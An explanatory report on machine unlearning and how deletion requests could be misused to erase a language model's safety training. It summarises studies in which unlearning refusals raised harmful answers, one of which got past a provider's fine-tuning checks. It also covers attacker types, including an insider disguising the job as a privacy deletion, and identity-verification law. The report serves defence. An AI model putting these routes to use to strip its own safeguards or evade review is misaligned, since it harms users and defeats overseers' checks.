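# Misuse of machine unlearning to erase safety training, and the checks on deletion requests

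## How machine unlearning, safety training and deletion requests work

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model without retraining it from scratch. Interest in it grew out of European privacy law, under which a person can demand that a company erase data about them. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but this doesn't remove any influence the row had on a model already trained on it. Researchers have since proposed using unlearning to remove copyrighted books, dangerous knowledge and much else that a developer might regret having trained on.

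Developers can also apply unlearning methods to the examples that train chat models to decline harmful requests, which may weaken the models' refusals. Whether a deletion request could cause this depends a good deal on how the company deletes data, which often doesn't involve unlearning.

### Forget set, retain set and the objective

A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, computes how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. It does this using billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives high probability to the text in its training data. Each example slightly changes a great many weights, which many other examples also change. This is why an AI cannot simply "delete row 42", as Kolpakov puts it in *The AI right to unlearn*.

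To begin unlearning, the developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence on the model should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves as if it had been trained on the retain set alone.

One can of course just train that second model. The literature calls this exact unlearning, although it is really a way of doing without unlearning. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the formal condition. Let *A* be the training algorithm, *D* the dataset and *z* the example that has to go. An unlearning procedure *R* is exact if

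$$R(D, A(D), z) =_d A(D \setminus \{z\})$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same probability distribution as". The condition concerns distributions because training involves chance (the order of the examples, for one), so that even two runs on identical data end with different weights.

Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much. A scheme called SISA reduces the cost by splitting the training set into *N* separate parts, training one model on each and combining their answers. A deletion then means retraining only one of the models, at roughly 1/*N* of the cost. The drawback, as Liu (2024) notes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, is that large models owe much of their ability to their size and to training on all the data at once. A developer also has to adopt such a scheme before training begins. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning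 Doesn't Do What You Think* that it cannot be added to an existing model such as Meta's Llama 3 405B.

That leaves approximate unlearning, which starts from the finished model and continues training it for a short while (fine-tuning) towards a different goal. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the goal in its usual form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)$$

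Here θ stands for the weights, and the procedure looks for the weights that make the sum as small as possible. The forget loss, $\mathcal{L}_f$, gets smaller as the model gets worse at reproducing the forget set. The retain loss, $\mathcal{L}_r$, is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, so it gets smaller as the model gets better there. The number λ, zero or greater, sets the exchange rate between the two. At λ = 0 only forgetting counts, and a very large λ leaves the model almost as it was. (Readers who go to the literature will meet a minus sign in front of the forget loss in some versions, among them *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). There the forget loss stands for the error on the forget set, which the procedure should increase. The goal is the same.)

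In theory, the retain set is everything outside the forget set. According to *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), it typically has two parts, "neighbour" data that resemble the forget set and data that cover general knowledge, though some benchmarks use only the neighbours. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) describes how models increasingly lose what they should have kept as unlearning proceeds, particularly knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover. This is the formula's weak point for safety, because if the developer includes biographies and encyclopaedia facts but no refusals, no term measures the loss of refusals, and the procedure can score very well while the model becomes less safe.

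Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which makes the small change to the weights that most reduces the prediction error on each batch of examples. Gradient ascent makes the opposite change on the forget set, in the hope of undoing the original training. Its loss is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues ran the method by itself on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 5% of the data as the forget set. The model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero. On the forget set it briefly resembled a retrained model, but then its output turned to gibberish. They attribute the collapse to the size of the steps, which doesn't shrink for examples the model has already forgotten.

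Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their remedy. They derived it from direct preference optimization, a method for training models on human preferences, in which each example consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. NPO discards the better response and treats every answer in the forget set as a worse one. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

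where *r* compares the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* now with its probability before unlearning began, and β is a positive setting. Differentiating the loss gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. At the outset *r* is 1 and so is the weight, which means that NPO starts out as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely the weight shrinks towards zero, and a forgotten example stops pushing. (With β close to zero this brake disappears and plain gradient ascent returns.) On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results with NPO while forgetting half of the data or more, where earlier methods already struggled with a tenth. One should keep the setting in mind, though. The model had learned those biographies from a small, tidy, synthetic dataset, and a fact that turns up in many forms across the web is a much harder thing to isolate.

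### Where refusals come from

After pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for help with a crime. It learns to refuse later, from safety training data, which takes two main forms. Demonstrations pair a request with a good answer, which for a harmful request is a refusal or a safe partial answer. Preference judgements record which of two responses to the same request is better. In the standard set-up that Zhang and colleagues describe, a model generates both responses, a person picks the better one, and training then makes that response more likely relative to the other.

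When the preferred response is a refusal, preference training raises the probability of that refusal. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses much the same mathematics to lower that probability when the refusal is part of a forget set. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists preserving safety features during unlearning among the unsolved problems.

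Several groups contribute to safety training data. A developer's staff write the rules about what the model should decline, and usually some of the harder examples. Contractors write demonstrations and rank responses in bulk. Users contribute when a company trains on their conversations or ratings, and other models can generate candidate responses or judge them against written rules. So a person who wrote a piece of safety training data may well be from outside the company and have privacy rights of their own. The data can also concern privacy directly. OpenAI says that it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as their addresses. If a deletion meant to protect one person's privacy damaged those examples, the model could reveal other people's private information.

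Safety training data make up a small share of a model's training data because safety training has a narrower purpose than pretraining. Pretraining teaches language and knowledge of the world, which takes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Safety training draws on that knowledge to teach the model when to hold back, and its examples are expensive because each requires a person's judgement. In an invented but plausible case, 100,000 refusals of 200 tokens each total 20 million tokens, or 0.002% of the size of a one-trillion-token pretraining set. Deleting a thousand web pages would barely change the pretraining data, but deleting a thousand refusals would remove 1% of the safety data and, if they all dealt with the same hazard, might remove nearly all the safety examples on that subject.

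### Four things that "delete" can mean

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets people demand that a company delete their personal data. This right to erasure, also known as the right to be forgotten, has exceptions, such as when the company must keep the data to meet a legal obligation or when the public interest requires it. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives a similar right, and businesses have 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension. Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering models as well as their training data, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this reading is still very much open to debate.

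A company that receives a deletion request can act in four different places.

1. It can delete the stored record: the account, the conversation, the document. Any model that it has already trained on the record stays exactly as it was.
2. It can remove the data from the training set before the next training run. The next model then owes nothing directly to the data, while the current one stays in service unchanged.
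3. It can change the weights of the current model. This is machine unlearning.
4. It can filter outputs, with software that checks prompts or answers and blocks the ones that contain the person's data. The data may remain in the training set and in the weights, and the company may even have to keep a copy so that the filter can recognise them.

The line between changing the weights and suppressing outputs is less clear than the list suggests. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as output suppression, because the methods make certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. Their doubt is reasonable, since *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by training a model a little further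 or by wording prompts to get around its restrictions.

The four actions have very different effects on a model's safety. Erasing a stored conversation or adding a filter leaves all of the model's existing refusals in place. The risk arises when a company removes safety training data from its next training run or unlearns it from the model already in service. A developer would normally test a newly trained model before releasing it, whereas unlearning changes a model that has already passed its tests.

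None of the four matches the legal idea of erasure very well, and Bogen and colleagues explain why in the most detail. Hiding data from users leaves them in the model, which matters if the objection was to the training itself. Even when data are removed, a model can still produce similar content from what remains. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images under Creative Commons licences, still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because people had photographed him at Disney World and shared the pictures. Similarly, a model could infer someone's health from data about similar people, even after a perfect deletion of that person's data. Controlling a model or its outputs also doesn't control what people do with those outputs.

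Bogen and colleagues add a further mismatch, which is the important one for safety. Unlearning affects things that nobody meant to change, and not always predictably. Most of the discussion treats this as a loss of quality, where the model gets slightly worse at unrelated questions, but unlearning could also affect the model's refusals.

Measurement is a legal problem as well. Barez and colleagues observe that legal rules assume data are either deleted or not, while the technical result is a matter of degree. Kolpakov finds no consensus on what would count as successful erasure from such a model. A company with a deadline and no agreed test for success has good reason to prefer a filter, because it is much easier to show that a filter works than that the data are gone from the weights.

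### What providers do in 2026

In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, brought four academic experts together with data protection regulators from several countries. Gray and Smith (2025) report in *Technologist Roundtable* that the group agreed exact and approximate unlearning were primarily research topics and that developers were not yet routinely deploying either. Most developers opted for suppression filters instead. (Two of the four experts, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Liu, also co-wrote the paper by Bogen and colleagues, so the two sources are not wholly independent.) More than a year later, little seems to have changed. Cianfarani and Cohen describe unlearning methods as "not yet suitable for large-scale deployments", and treat deletion from the weights of a deployed model as something individuals "may one day" be able to request.

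OpenAI's pages fit this account. In a current help page, *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI explains that the GDPR and some other laws may allow people to ask it to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. The request form in its Privacy Portal is called "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". OpenAI is offering to change what users see, which has a precedent in European law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that Google could meet such requests by dropping links from the search results shown in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. OpenAI also says that it removes personal identifiers from its training sets "wherever possible", but it does this before training as a general practice, not in response to one person's request.

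OpenAI received 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, about two thousand a day, and completed 739,248 of them in whole or in part, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Completing a request most likely meant removing accounts, conversations and other stored records rather than making a model unlearn the data, since OpenAI could hardly have retrained a model for each request.

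In 2024, Liu proposed that a company could collect deletion requests and satisfy them together when it next trains a model, using the example of OpenAI retraining yearly. The experts at the 2025 roundtable saw two obstacles. Removing a lot of data at once may degrade a model in ways unrelated to the requests, and as model families mature, developers may update an existing base model for longer before they train a new one from scratch.

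If unlearning on request does become available, it may well come first for fine-tuning data, which Liu considers much more tractable than pretraining data. Gray and Smith report that experts at the roundtable suggested training a base model on uncontroversial material, then adding the data people are more likely to withdraw, and saving a copy of the model before each addition. A developer could then return to the saved copy and repeat only the last stage without the deleted examples, which would achieve exact unlearning with a manageable amount of computation. Safety training data also belong to these late stages, so the first deletions to become practical would be in the part of training where a model learns to refuse requests.

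## What unlearning can do to a model's safety behaviour

If unlearning on request begins with fine-tuning data, it will begin close to the data that teach a model to refuse. Two groups have measured the effects of unlearning those data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measured how much less likely refusals become. Song, Kim and colleagues, in *Refusal Is Not an Option*, measured how often the changed models then give harmful answers. Both are laboratory studies, since developers don't yet routinely unlearn data on request.

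### One deletion, four training histories

Yu and colleagues at Princeton wanted to know whether unlearning can reliably match retraining, and used safety training only as a test case. Developers train models in stages, and the group suspected that the order of the stages would affect the result.

They started with five base models that had only been pretrained: Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B (the last number is the size in billions of weights). They trained each model on four datasets in turn. These contained 4,000 examples of following instructions, 4,000 questions and answers about TOFU's fictitious authors, 8,000 school maths problems, and 4,500 refusals of unsafe questions, all with nearly the same opening words. They made four versions of each model, with the safety dataset first, second, third or last and the other three always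 in the same order, so all four versions saw the same data.

The group then unlearned the whole safety dataset from all twenty models, using three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. SimNPO, a simplified NPO, replaces the ratio *r* in the loss with the answer's current probability, so it needs no copy of the original model for comparison. None of the methods used a retain set (λ = 0 in the usual objective), so nothing rewarded a model for keeping its maths or its knowledge of the authors.

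Their measure of success is the forget score:

$$\text{forget score} = \overline{\log \pi_{\text{before}}} - \overline{\log \pi_{\text{after}}}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a refusal, and the bar stands for an average over "Sorry, I can not assist you" and 20 rewordings such as "I'm unable to assist". A score of zero means that refusals are as likely as they were, and a higher score means that they have become less likely. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B after one pass through the forget set:

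| Position of safety training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.851 | 2.184 | 1.788 |
| Second | 7.203 | 2.212 | 1.652 |
| Third | 8.217 | 3.445 | 1.734 |
| Last | 2.920 | 0.683 | 0.668 |

Because the score is a difference of logarithms, exponentiating it gives a ratio of probabilities. Assuming natural logarithms, which are usual in this field, a score of 14.851 means that a typical refusal became about 2.8 million times less likely, and a score of 2.92 means about 19 times less likely. If a refusal had a probability of 90% beforehand, that probability would fall to about 3 in 10 million in the model that had its safety training first, and to about 5% in the model that had it last. Even the more resistant model would have mostly stopped giving that refusal.

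Unlearning is slowest when it directly follows the training it is meant to undo, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. They report one exception among the fifteen combinations of model and method, but their table contains two, both for SimNPO on Qwen models, where the score was lowest when safety training came first. Unlearning also doesn't get steadily slower the later safety training comes. On Llama 8B, gradient ascent removed slightly more when safety training came third than when it came second. The result seems to depend on whether any other training came afterwards.

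The scores for the 13B and 14B models are much lower, mostly below 1, but the group unlearned those two models with half the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights). The lower scores therefore don't show that large models keep their refusals better. On Qwen 14B with safety training last, gradient ascent and NPO scored −0.855, which means that refusals became more likely. That result would be hard to predict from the description of either method.

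The group also has a proof that the order of training matters, for a much simpler model. Take a linear regression with more weights than it needs, and train it on datasets *A* and *B* in both orders. The two versions end with slightly different weights. Call the difference $\Delta_0$. Now run gradient ascent on the same forget set for both, with *k* examples $X$, targets $y$ and step size η. Each step is

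$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}(X\theta_{t-1} - y)$$

Subtracting one version's step from the other's cancels the targets and leaves

$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k}X^{\top}X\right)^{t}\Delta_0$$

The matrix in brackets stretches every direction that the forget set touches and leaves the others unchanged. With repeated stretching, the difference grows exponentially, so after enough steps at least one of the two versions must be far from the retrained model. A language model isn't a linear regression, though, and the experiments show only that the models drift apart within a few steps, not that the drift is exponential.

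A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues unlearned harmful answers instead. They taught Llama 3.2 3B two differently worded harmful answers and one refusal for each of 40 unsafe prompts, in all six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the harmful wordings. In four of the orders, the model lost only that wording. In the two where it had learned the targeted wording first, both harmful answers became less likely than the refusal. A developer who unlearns harmful answers to make a model safer could therefore succeed with one model and fail with another that had learned the same data in a different order.

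The figures for Llama 8B have no confidence intervals, because training was expensive and the group repeated runs with different random seeds only on the smallest models. A more important limitation for safety is that the forget score measures the likelihood of refusals, not of harmful answers. A model that no longer says "Sorry, I can not assist you" might help with the crime, decline in some other way, or produce nonsense, which is a real possibility under gradient ascent. In the model that scored 14.851, the average log-likelihood of correct answers about the fictitious authors also shifted by about 2.5. That is a twelvefold change in likelihood, compared with a twofold change in the model that scored 2.92. Part of the higher score may therefore reflect a general breakdown of the model.

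### From lost refusals to harmful answers

Song and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, measured harmfulness as the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that LLaMA-Guard, a safety classifier, marks as unsafe. They assume that a company offers a language model online and accepts unlearning requests from its users. The attacker is one of these users and can send prompts and read the answers, but cannot see the weights and doesn't know which unlearning method the company uses.

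On a benchmark of 300 harmful prompts, unlearning requests raised the score from 7.3 to as much as 67.0 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 5.0 to as much as 77.3 for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 7.7 to 17.0 when the group imitated unlearning through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. (They also built a classifier to detect such requests.)

The models otherwise remained useful. Llama's average over five general benchmarks fell only from 55.3 to 53.9 under NPO, the method that produced the 67.0. A company that tested only general ability after a deletion would have seen nothing alarming. Researchers who develop unlearning methods often test this way. For example, *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model has stayed useful by how well it still predicts harmless text. A loss of refusals would probably hardly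 affect that measure.

The harmfulness score can also overstate the harm. After gradient ascent, Phi answered most harmful prompts by repeating a single word or with similar nonsense, which the classifier can mark as unsafe. Song and colleagues rightly exclude these cases from their comparison, because such answers are a fault in the service but don't help anyone commit a crime.

Song and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's rise was much smaller partly because OpenAI's safeguards caught some harmful answers when the model was in use, and partly because the service's restricted settings kept the researchers from tuning the procedure. The result doesn't show how far GPT-4o's own refusals had weakened behind those safeguards.

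The effect also depends on the unlearning method, which a defender has some freedom to choose. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families. One family, which includes gradient ascent and NPO, pushes the model's predictions away from what they were. Another scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set. The third, rejection-based methods, trains the model to decline questions about the forget set, for instance with "I don't know". If somebody put refusals into the forget set, a rejection-based method would replace one refusal with another, so it would probably do little harm. Fan and colleagues didn't test this, since they studied the removal of dangerous knowledge, but the experiment would take few resources.

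All the models in the Princeton and KAIST experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and it is unclear how well the numbers apply to the models of 2026. Results from small models are also a poor basis for predictions about large ones. Mahmood and colleagues unlearned facts about named people from models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Before and after unlearning, they measured the probability that each model gave, early in its answers, to words associated with the person. In an 8B Qwen model the probability rose elevenfold, even though the model now rarely mentioned the person's name. In a 14B Qwen model it fell to less than a twentieth of its original value. The effect reversed between two sizes of the same model family, though refusals may well behave differently from facts about people.

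### Whether a loss in one domain spreads to others

A deletion request might remove a model's refusals about one hazard, such as malware. This could also make the model more willing to help with fraud or weapons, which a reviewer would miss if they assumed the damage stayed in one domain and checked only there.

In the KAIST experiments, Song and colleagues split Llama's harmful answers into the benchmark's ten categories and found increases in all of them. Malware tended to be among the most affected categories, and hate, harassment and violence among the least. But the requests had covered many kinds of harm, so the increases don't show that unlearning refusals in one category weakens refusals in others. Testing that would require unlearning refusals in a single category and checking whether harmful answers increase in the other nine.

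There is a reason to expect some spread. Suppose gradient ascent takes one step on example *a*, changing the weights by $\eta g_a$, where $g_a$ is the gradient of the error on *a*. To a first approximation, the error on another example *b* changes by

$$\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = \eta\, \lVert g_a\rVert\, \lVert g_b\rVert \cos\varphi$$

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is close to 1, forgetting *a* damages *b* about as much as *a* itself, at least when the gradients are of similar length. If it is close to 0, *b* escapes.

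Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, measured this cosine between forget and retain data in two image classifiers. It was 0.990 and 0.999 in versions that stopped training at the usual point, and 0.521 and 0.426 in versions trained far longer, past a late jump in performance called grokking. Unlearning did less damage to what the grokked versions should have kept. These numbers aren't estimates for refusals in a chat model. Still, refusals on different subjects often share their wording and presumably some of the processing that leads to it, so a high cosine between them wouldn't be surprising, and a developer could measure it directly.

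A deletion can weaken safety even when the forget set contains no refusals. Barez and colleagues point out that a model that has lost detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid similar ones in a new setting. They add that when a company handles requests one after another, each deletion starts from a model that earlier deletions have already degraded.

### Who could start a harmful deletion

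An outside requester has the least access, with only a chat window or programming interface and whatever form the company provides for deletion requests. The requester might want answers that the model currently refuses to give, or might want to embarrass the company by making its model misbehave for everyone. This is the attacker in the KAIST threat model, which generously assumes that the company unlearns text the requester supplies without first looking for it in the training data. This is technically possible because an unlearning method runs on any text. However, a request under privacy law concerns data that the company holds, and a company that unlearned only records found in its own training set would block much of this attack.

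A coordinated group, or one person with several accounts, has no more access than a single outsider but can keep each request small. Song and colleagues found that harmfulness still rose roughly fivefold on average with 50 examples instead of about 500, and that the effect grew over a series of requests with 30 examples each. Processing the harmful requests in one batch with ten times as many harmless ones didn't prevent the damage.

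The group needn't be malicious. Twenty contractors might leave after a dispute over pay, and each might ask the company to delete the 500 refusals he or she wrote. If the safety dataset contained 100,000 refusals, these requests would together remove a tenth of it. The contractors may not have thought about the model's behaviour at all. They may or may not have a right to the deletion, but they are who they claim to be, and the records are in the training set.

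A customer of a training service can do more, since the service exists to change a model's weights. The customer uploads examples, often pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the company trains a copy of its model on them. The obvious motive for misuse is to get a model that doesn't refuse and is more capable than any available for download. The GPT-4o experiment is an example of customer training, although the paper presents it as evidence about unlearning requests. It changed only a customer's copy, so ordinary ChatGPT users would have noticed nothing.

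An employee with permission to start training jobs has the most direct access, and can choose the forget set, set λ to zero and perhaps skip the tests afterwards. Possible motives include sabotage, a bribe, or a sincere belief that the model refuses far too much. An automated job inside the company could do the same damage by accident, for example if a faulty filter selected every record from one supplier of safety data. An outsider with stolen credentials could also start a training job. The Princeton experiments come closest to this case, because Yu and colleagues had the weights and the complete safety dataset.

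### Is this only fine-tuning by another name?

Unlearning arguably adds little to the existing danger, because anyone who has a model's weights can already remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Song and colleagues cite work in which even harmless examples weakened the safeguards. Yu and colleagues describe unlearning safety data as conceptually a form of "jailbreak tuning", or fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing. It is therefore unclear why an attacker would bother with a deletion request.

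The objection is correct for models with public weights, because anyone who wants a Llama or Phi model without refusals can download one and fine-tune it in an afternoon. The most dramatic KAIST figures come from those models, so they are very weak evidence of new danger. They are still useful because they show what the procedure would do to a similar model whose weights a company kept private.

The matter is less clear with a training service. Song and colleagues also tried three established kinds of harmful fine-tuning on GPT-4o, and OpenAI's data checks rejected all three. A fourth kind, which used harmless data, passed the checks but barely changed the score. The unlearning data passed and roughly doubled it. So at the time of the test, a customer could raise the score much more with unlearning than with ordinary fine-tuning. The group reported the problem to OpenAI, and a provider that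 knows about it can extend its checks.

The objection fails for a hosted model that everyone uses, because an outsider cannot fine-tune it. The company controls the weights, and a deletion request would be one of the few ways for a stranger to change them. A person who gets round a model's refusals with a clever prompt affects one conversation, whereas a successful deletion would affect every user's conversations until somebody noticed. This difference is the best reason to put checks on deletion requests, but it applies only if the company changes the shared weights in response to them. As long as companies respond by adding filters and erasing records instead, the requests cannot affect the weights.

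An employee who can start training jobs would use a deletion request mainly as a disguise. They could fine-tune the model in secret instead, but an unexplained training run on harmful examples would invite questions. A job labelled as a privacy deletion, with a legal deadline, looks like routine work. The disguise helps less if the company reviews deletion jobs as carefully as other training runs.

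### Published warnings and the controls they propose

According to Song and colleagues, earlier studies of malicious deletion requests focused on image models, and used unlearning to activate hidden backdoors or reduce a classifier's accuracy. They describe their own attack as the first to use unlearning against a language model's safety training.

The warnings in other recent papers are brief. Liang and Li note in their broader impact statement that efficient changes to trained models might let malicious actors remove safety constraints. Their own results support the concern. In one of their experiments, a model that had trained past the late jump in performance needed 60 to 70% fewer steps to forget, which would help someone trying to remove refusals as much as it would help a privacy officer. Training the model that far took five to six times more training, which they don't recommend in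 practice. They call for ethical frameworks, regulatory oversight, institutional review and safeguards against misuse, but don't say what the safeguards should be.

Barez and colleagues doubt that a fully automated system can balance precise removal against a model's usefulness and safety, and suggest that combining automated detection with human oversight may be necessary. They concede that this would be hard to scale, and they don't say who should oversee what or when a person should step in.

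Both are general calls for oversight. The proposal to authenticate requesters and have humans review bulk deletions is much more specific, and it is unclear who first made it. Song and colleagues almost take the opposite view. They say a company could plausibly accept every request without inspection if its users were "verified and trusted", as with a private model inside an organisation, and they consider manual inspection infeasible for a service with a massive user base.

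I think they are right about the scale but wrong to treat verification as a substitute for inspecting the data. Authentication could expose one person behind twenty accounts, but it would not help with an employee who has valid credentials, or with contractors whose claims are genuine but whose data the model's refusals happen to depend on. Only someone who looked at the data would notice the problem. OpenAI alone received about two thousand deletion requests a day in 2024, so people could look closely at only a small fraction of them. The company would have to select those requests by what they would delete and how much.

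## Authenticating the requester and checking the right to delete

Before a company considers how a deletion would affect its model, it has to authenticate the requester by confirming that they are who they claim to be. It also has to establish their right to the deletion by checking whether the data concern or belong to them and whether a law or contract requires the company to delete the data.

These questions are easy to confuse because an ordinary request answers most of them at once. A user who signs in and asks the company to erase her chat history has shown that she controls the account and has pointed to her own data. Requests that could reach safety training data seldom settle so much together. A former contractor may prove his identity and still have no right to the deletion. If a sentence in the data is about a stranger, he may be entitled to have it erased but have no easy way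 to prove that he is the person it describes.

Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, list fake deletion requests among the risks of unlearning and add that malicious parties could use requests to burden a system with computation. The paper covers this in one sentence, whereas privacy law has much more detailed rules about who may request a deletion. Legislators wrote those rules to protect the people the data describes, not the users of a model.

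### Proof of identity

European law sets no fixed level of proof for a requester's identity. Under Article 12(6) of the GDPR, reprinted in *CHAPTER III* by Luxembourg's data regulator, the CNPD, a company may ask for additional information if it has "reasonable doubts" about who the requester is. European guidelines on access requests, available from the Polish regulator UODO, add that such a request must be proportionate to the type of data and the damage that could occur. The guidelines concern requests to see data, but Article 12(6) also covers erasure, so the same reasoning presumably applies.

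California is more specific. Under rules of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026), a business may verify an account holder through its usual login, but must make the person authenticate again before it deletes anything. That stops somebody who has merely found an unlocked laptop. For people without an account there are two grades of certainty:

- A "reasonable" degree may mean matching two data points from the requester with reliable data the business already holds.
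- A "reasonably high" degree may mean matching three, together with a declaration that the requester signs under penalty of perjury.

The grade of verification for a deletion depends on how sensitive the data are and how much a wrongful deletion would harm the consumer. In the agency's examples, deleting family photographs may require the higher grade, while deleting browsing history may require only the lower. The business must compare the requester's details with its existing records before it asks for more, and must delete any new information it collects soon after processing the request. It cannot charge for verification, so it must pay the notary if it requires a notarised statement.

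These rules fit safety training data rather poorly. They measure harm to the consumer, and the factors a business must consider don't mention other people, who would suffer most of the harm if a refusal were wrongly deleted. Two other provisions would better support a developer who wanted stricter proof for requests that affect safety data. One requires reasonable security measures against fraudulent verification. The other bars a business that suspects fraud on an account from deleting data until further checks show that the request is authentic.

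Each verification method has a weakness. A login costs almost nothing, but it only proves control of an account, so one person with twenty accounts can pass the check twenty times. Matching personal details works poorly against a relative or former partner, who knows the account holder's phone number and birthday. An identity document is stronger evidence and could reveal that one person is behind all twenty accounts, but it leaves the company with a store of documents that is a target for theft. California tells businesses to avoid collecting the most sensitive identifiers unless verification requires it. A business may instead use an outside verification service, which keeps the documents elsewhere but adds a cost to every check and may exclude people without standard papers.

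A sensible procedure would start with the requester's login or a match against existing records. It would ask for more proof of identity only when there is a specific reason to doubt the requester, or when a mistake would be hard to reverse. A passport check is rarely justified for erasing one stored conversation, but it might be for changing the weights of a model that everyone uses, if the law allows the check.

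### Too little proof, and too much

The best-known test of weak checks is *GDPArrrrr* (2019) by James Pavur and Casey Knerr. With Knerr's consent, Pavur wrote to 150 organisations in her name and asked for a copy of her data. Of the 83 that held data about her, 24% sent it without verifying who was asking, and another 16% asked for proof that would have been easy to forge. About 39% demanded strong proof. A further 3%, or two or three organisations, misunderstood the request and replied that they had deleted her data, although she had not asked them to.

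The experiment used one person's identity, took place a year after the GDPR took effect, and tested access requests rather than erasure requests, so its results can't be used as an error rate for deletion requests in 2026. Deletion could well be easier to exploit, since an employee can see the danger in sending personal data to a stranger but may feel that deleting something at a stranger's request protects privacy.

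Some companies also ask for too much identification. DPG Media, a magazine publisher, was fined for consistently requiring further information from people who asked to access or erase their data. Article 12(6) does not entitle a company to ask for more information automatically, according to ComplyCloud's *DPG Media fined for unnecessary ID requests*. In California, the data broker LocateSmarter required partial Social Security numbers before people could opt out of the sale of their information, according to Random Lengths News' *California Takes Historic Action Against Data Brokers* (2026). California forbids identity checks for opt-outs, presumably because stopping a sale by mistake does little harm.

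The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has reviewed their cross-border decisions on erasure and objection. It found that most of the cases involved no very critical breach and no serious consequences for the people concerned (EDPB, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, but the review covers only cases that reached a regulator, so it probably misses people who give up when a company asks for a passport.

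Penalties can also push a company to delete data too readily. California's Delete Act, which governs data brokers, allows a fine of $200 per day for each deletion request that a broker fails to process, according to Mondaq's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026). A thousand unprocessed requests could thus cost a broker $6 million in 30 days, whereas someone whose record is deleted by mistake may never notice.

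### Agents and California's deletion platform

In California, a consumer can also have an authorised agent, which may be a person or a company, make the request with the consumer's signed permission. The business may ask the agent for proof of that permission, and may also ask the consumer either to verify their own identity or to confirm that they gave the permission. It may not require a power of attorney or make the consumer resubmit the request.

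An agent with 5,000 clients can look exactly like a fraudster with 5,000 invented names, because in both cases the requests come from one sender, use the same wording and perhaps arrive within the same hour. Only the clients can tell the company whether the requests are genuine. The company could authenticate the agent once, check the signed permissions, and write to the clients for confirmation, at least where the requests would affect a model. But some genuine clients will ignore the message, and their requests will stall.

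California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) does something similar for a whole state. It serves consumers who want data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship, to delete their records. One request goes to every registered broker. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) contains the procedure:

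1. The state verifies that the person lives in California.
2. The person enters identifiers such as an email address, a phone number or a date of birth, which the state may verify at any time.
3. The platform hashes them, which means that it turns each one into a scrambled code. The same input always gives the same code.
4. Each broker downloads the codes at least every 45 days, puts its own records into a standard form (so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez"), hashes them in the same way and looks for matches.
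5. The broker deletes the personal information attached to each match, apart from exempt data, and reports the result.

The brokers are not allowed to contact consumers to verify requests, so they rely on the state's checks and on the match. This saves each person from proving their identity hundreds of times, but a mistake in the state's checks would spread to every broker.

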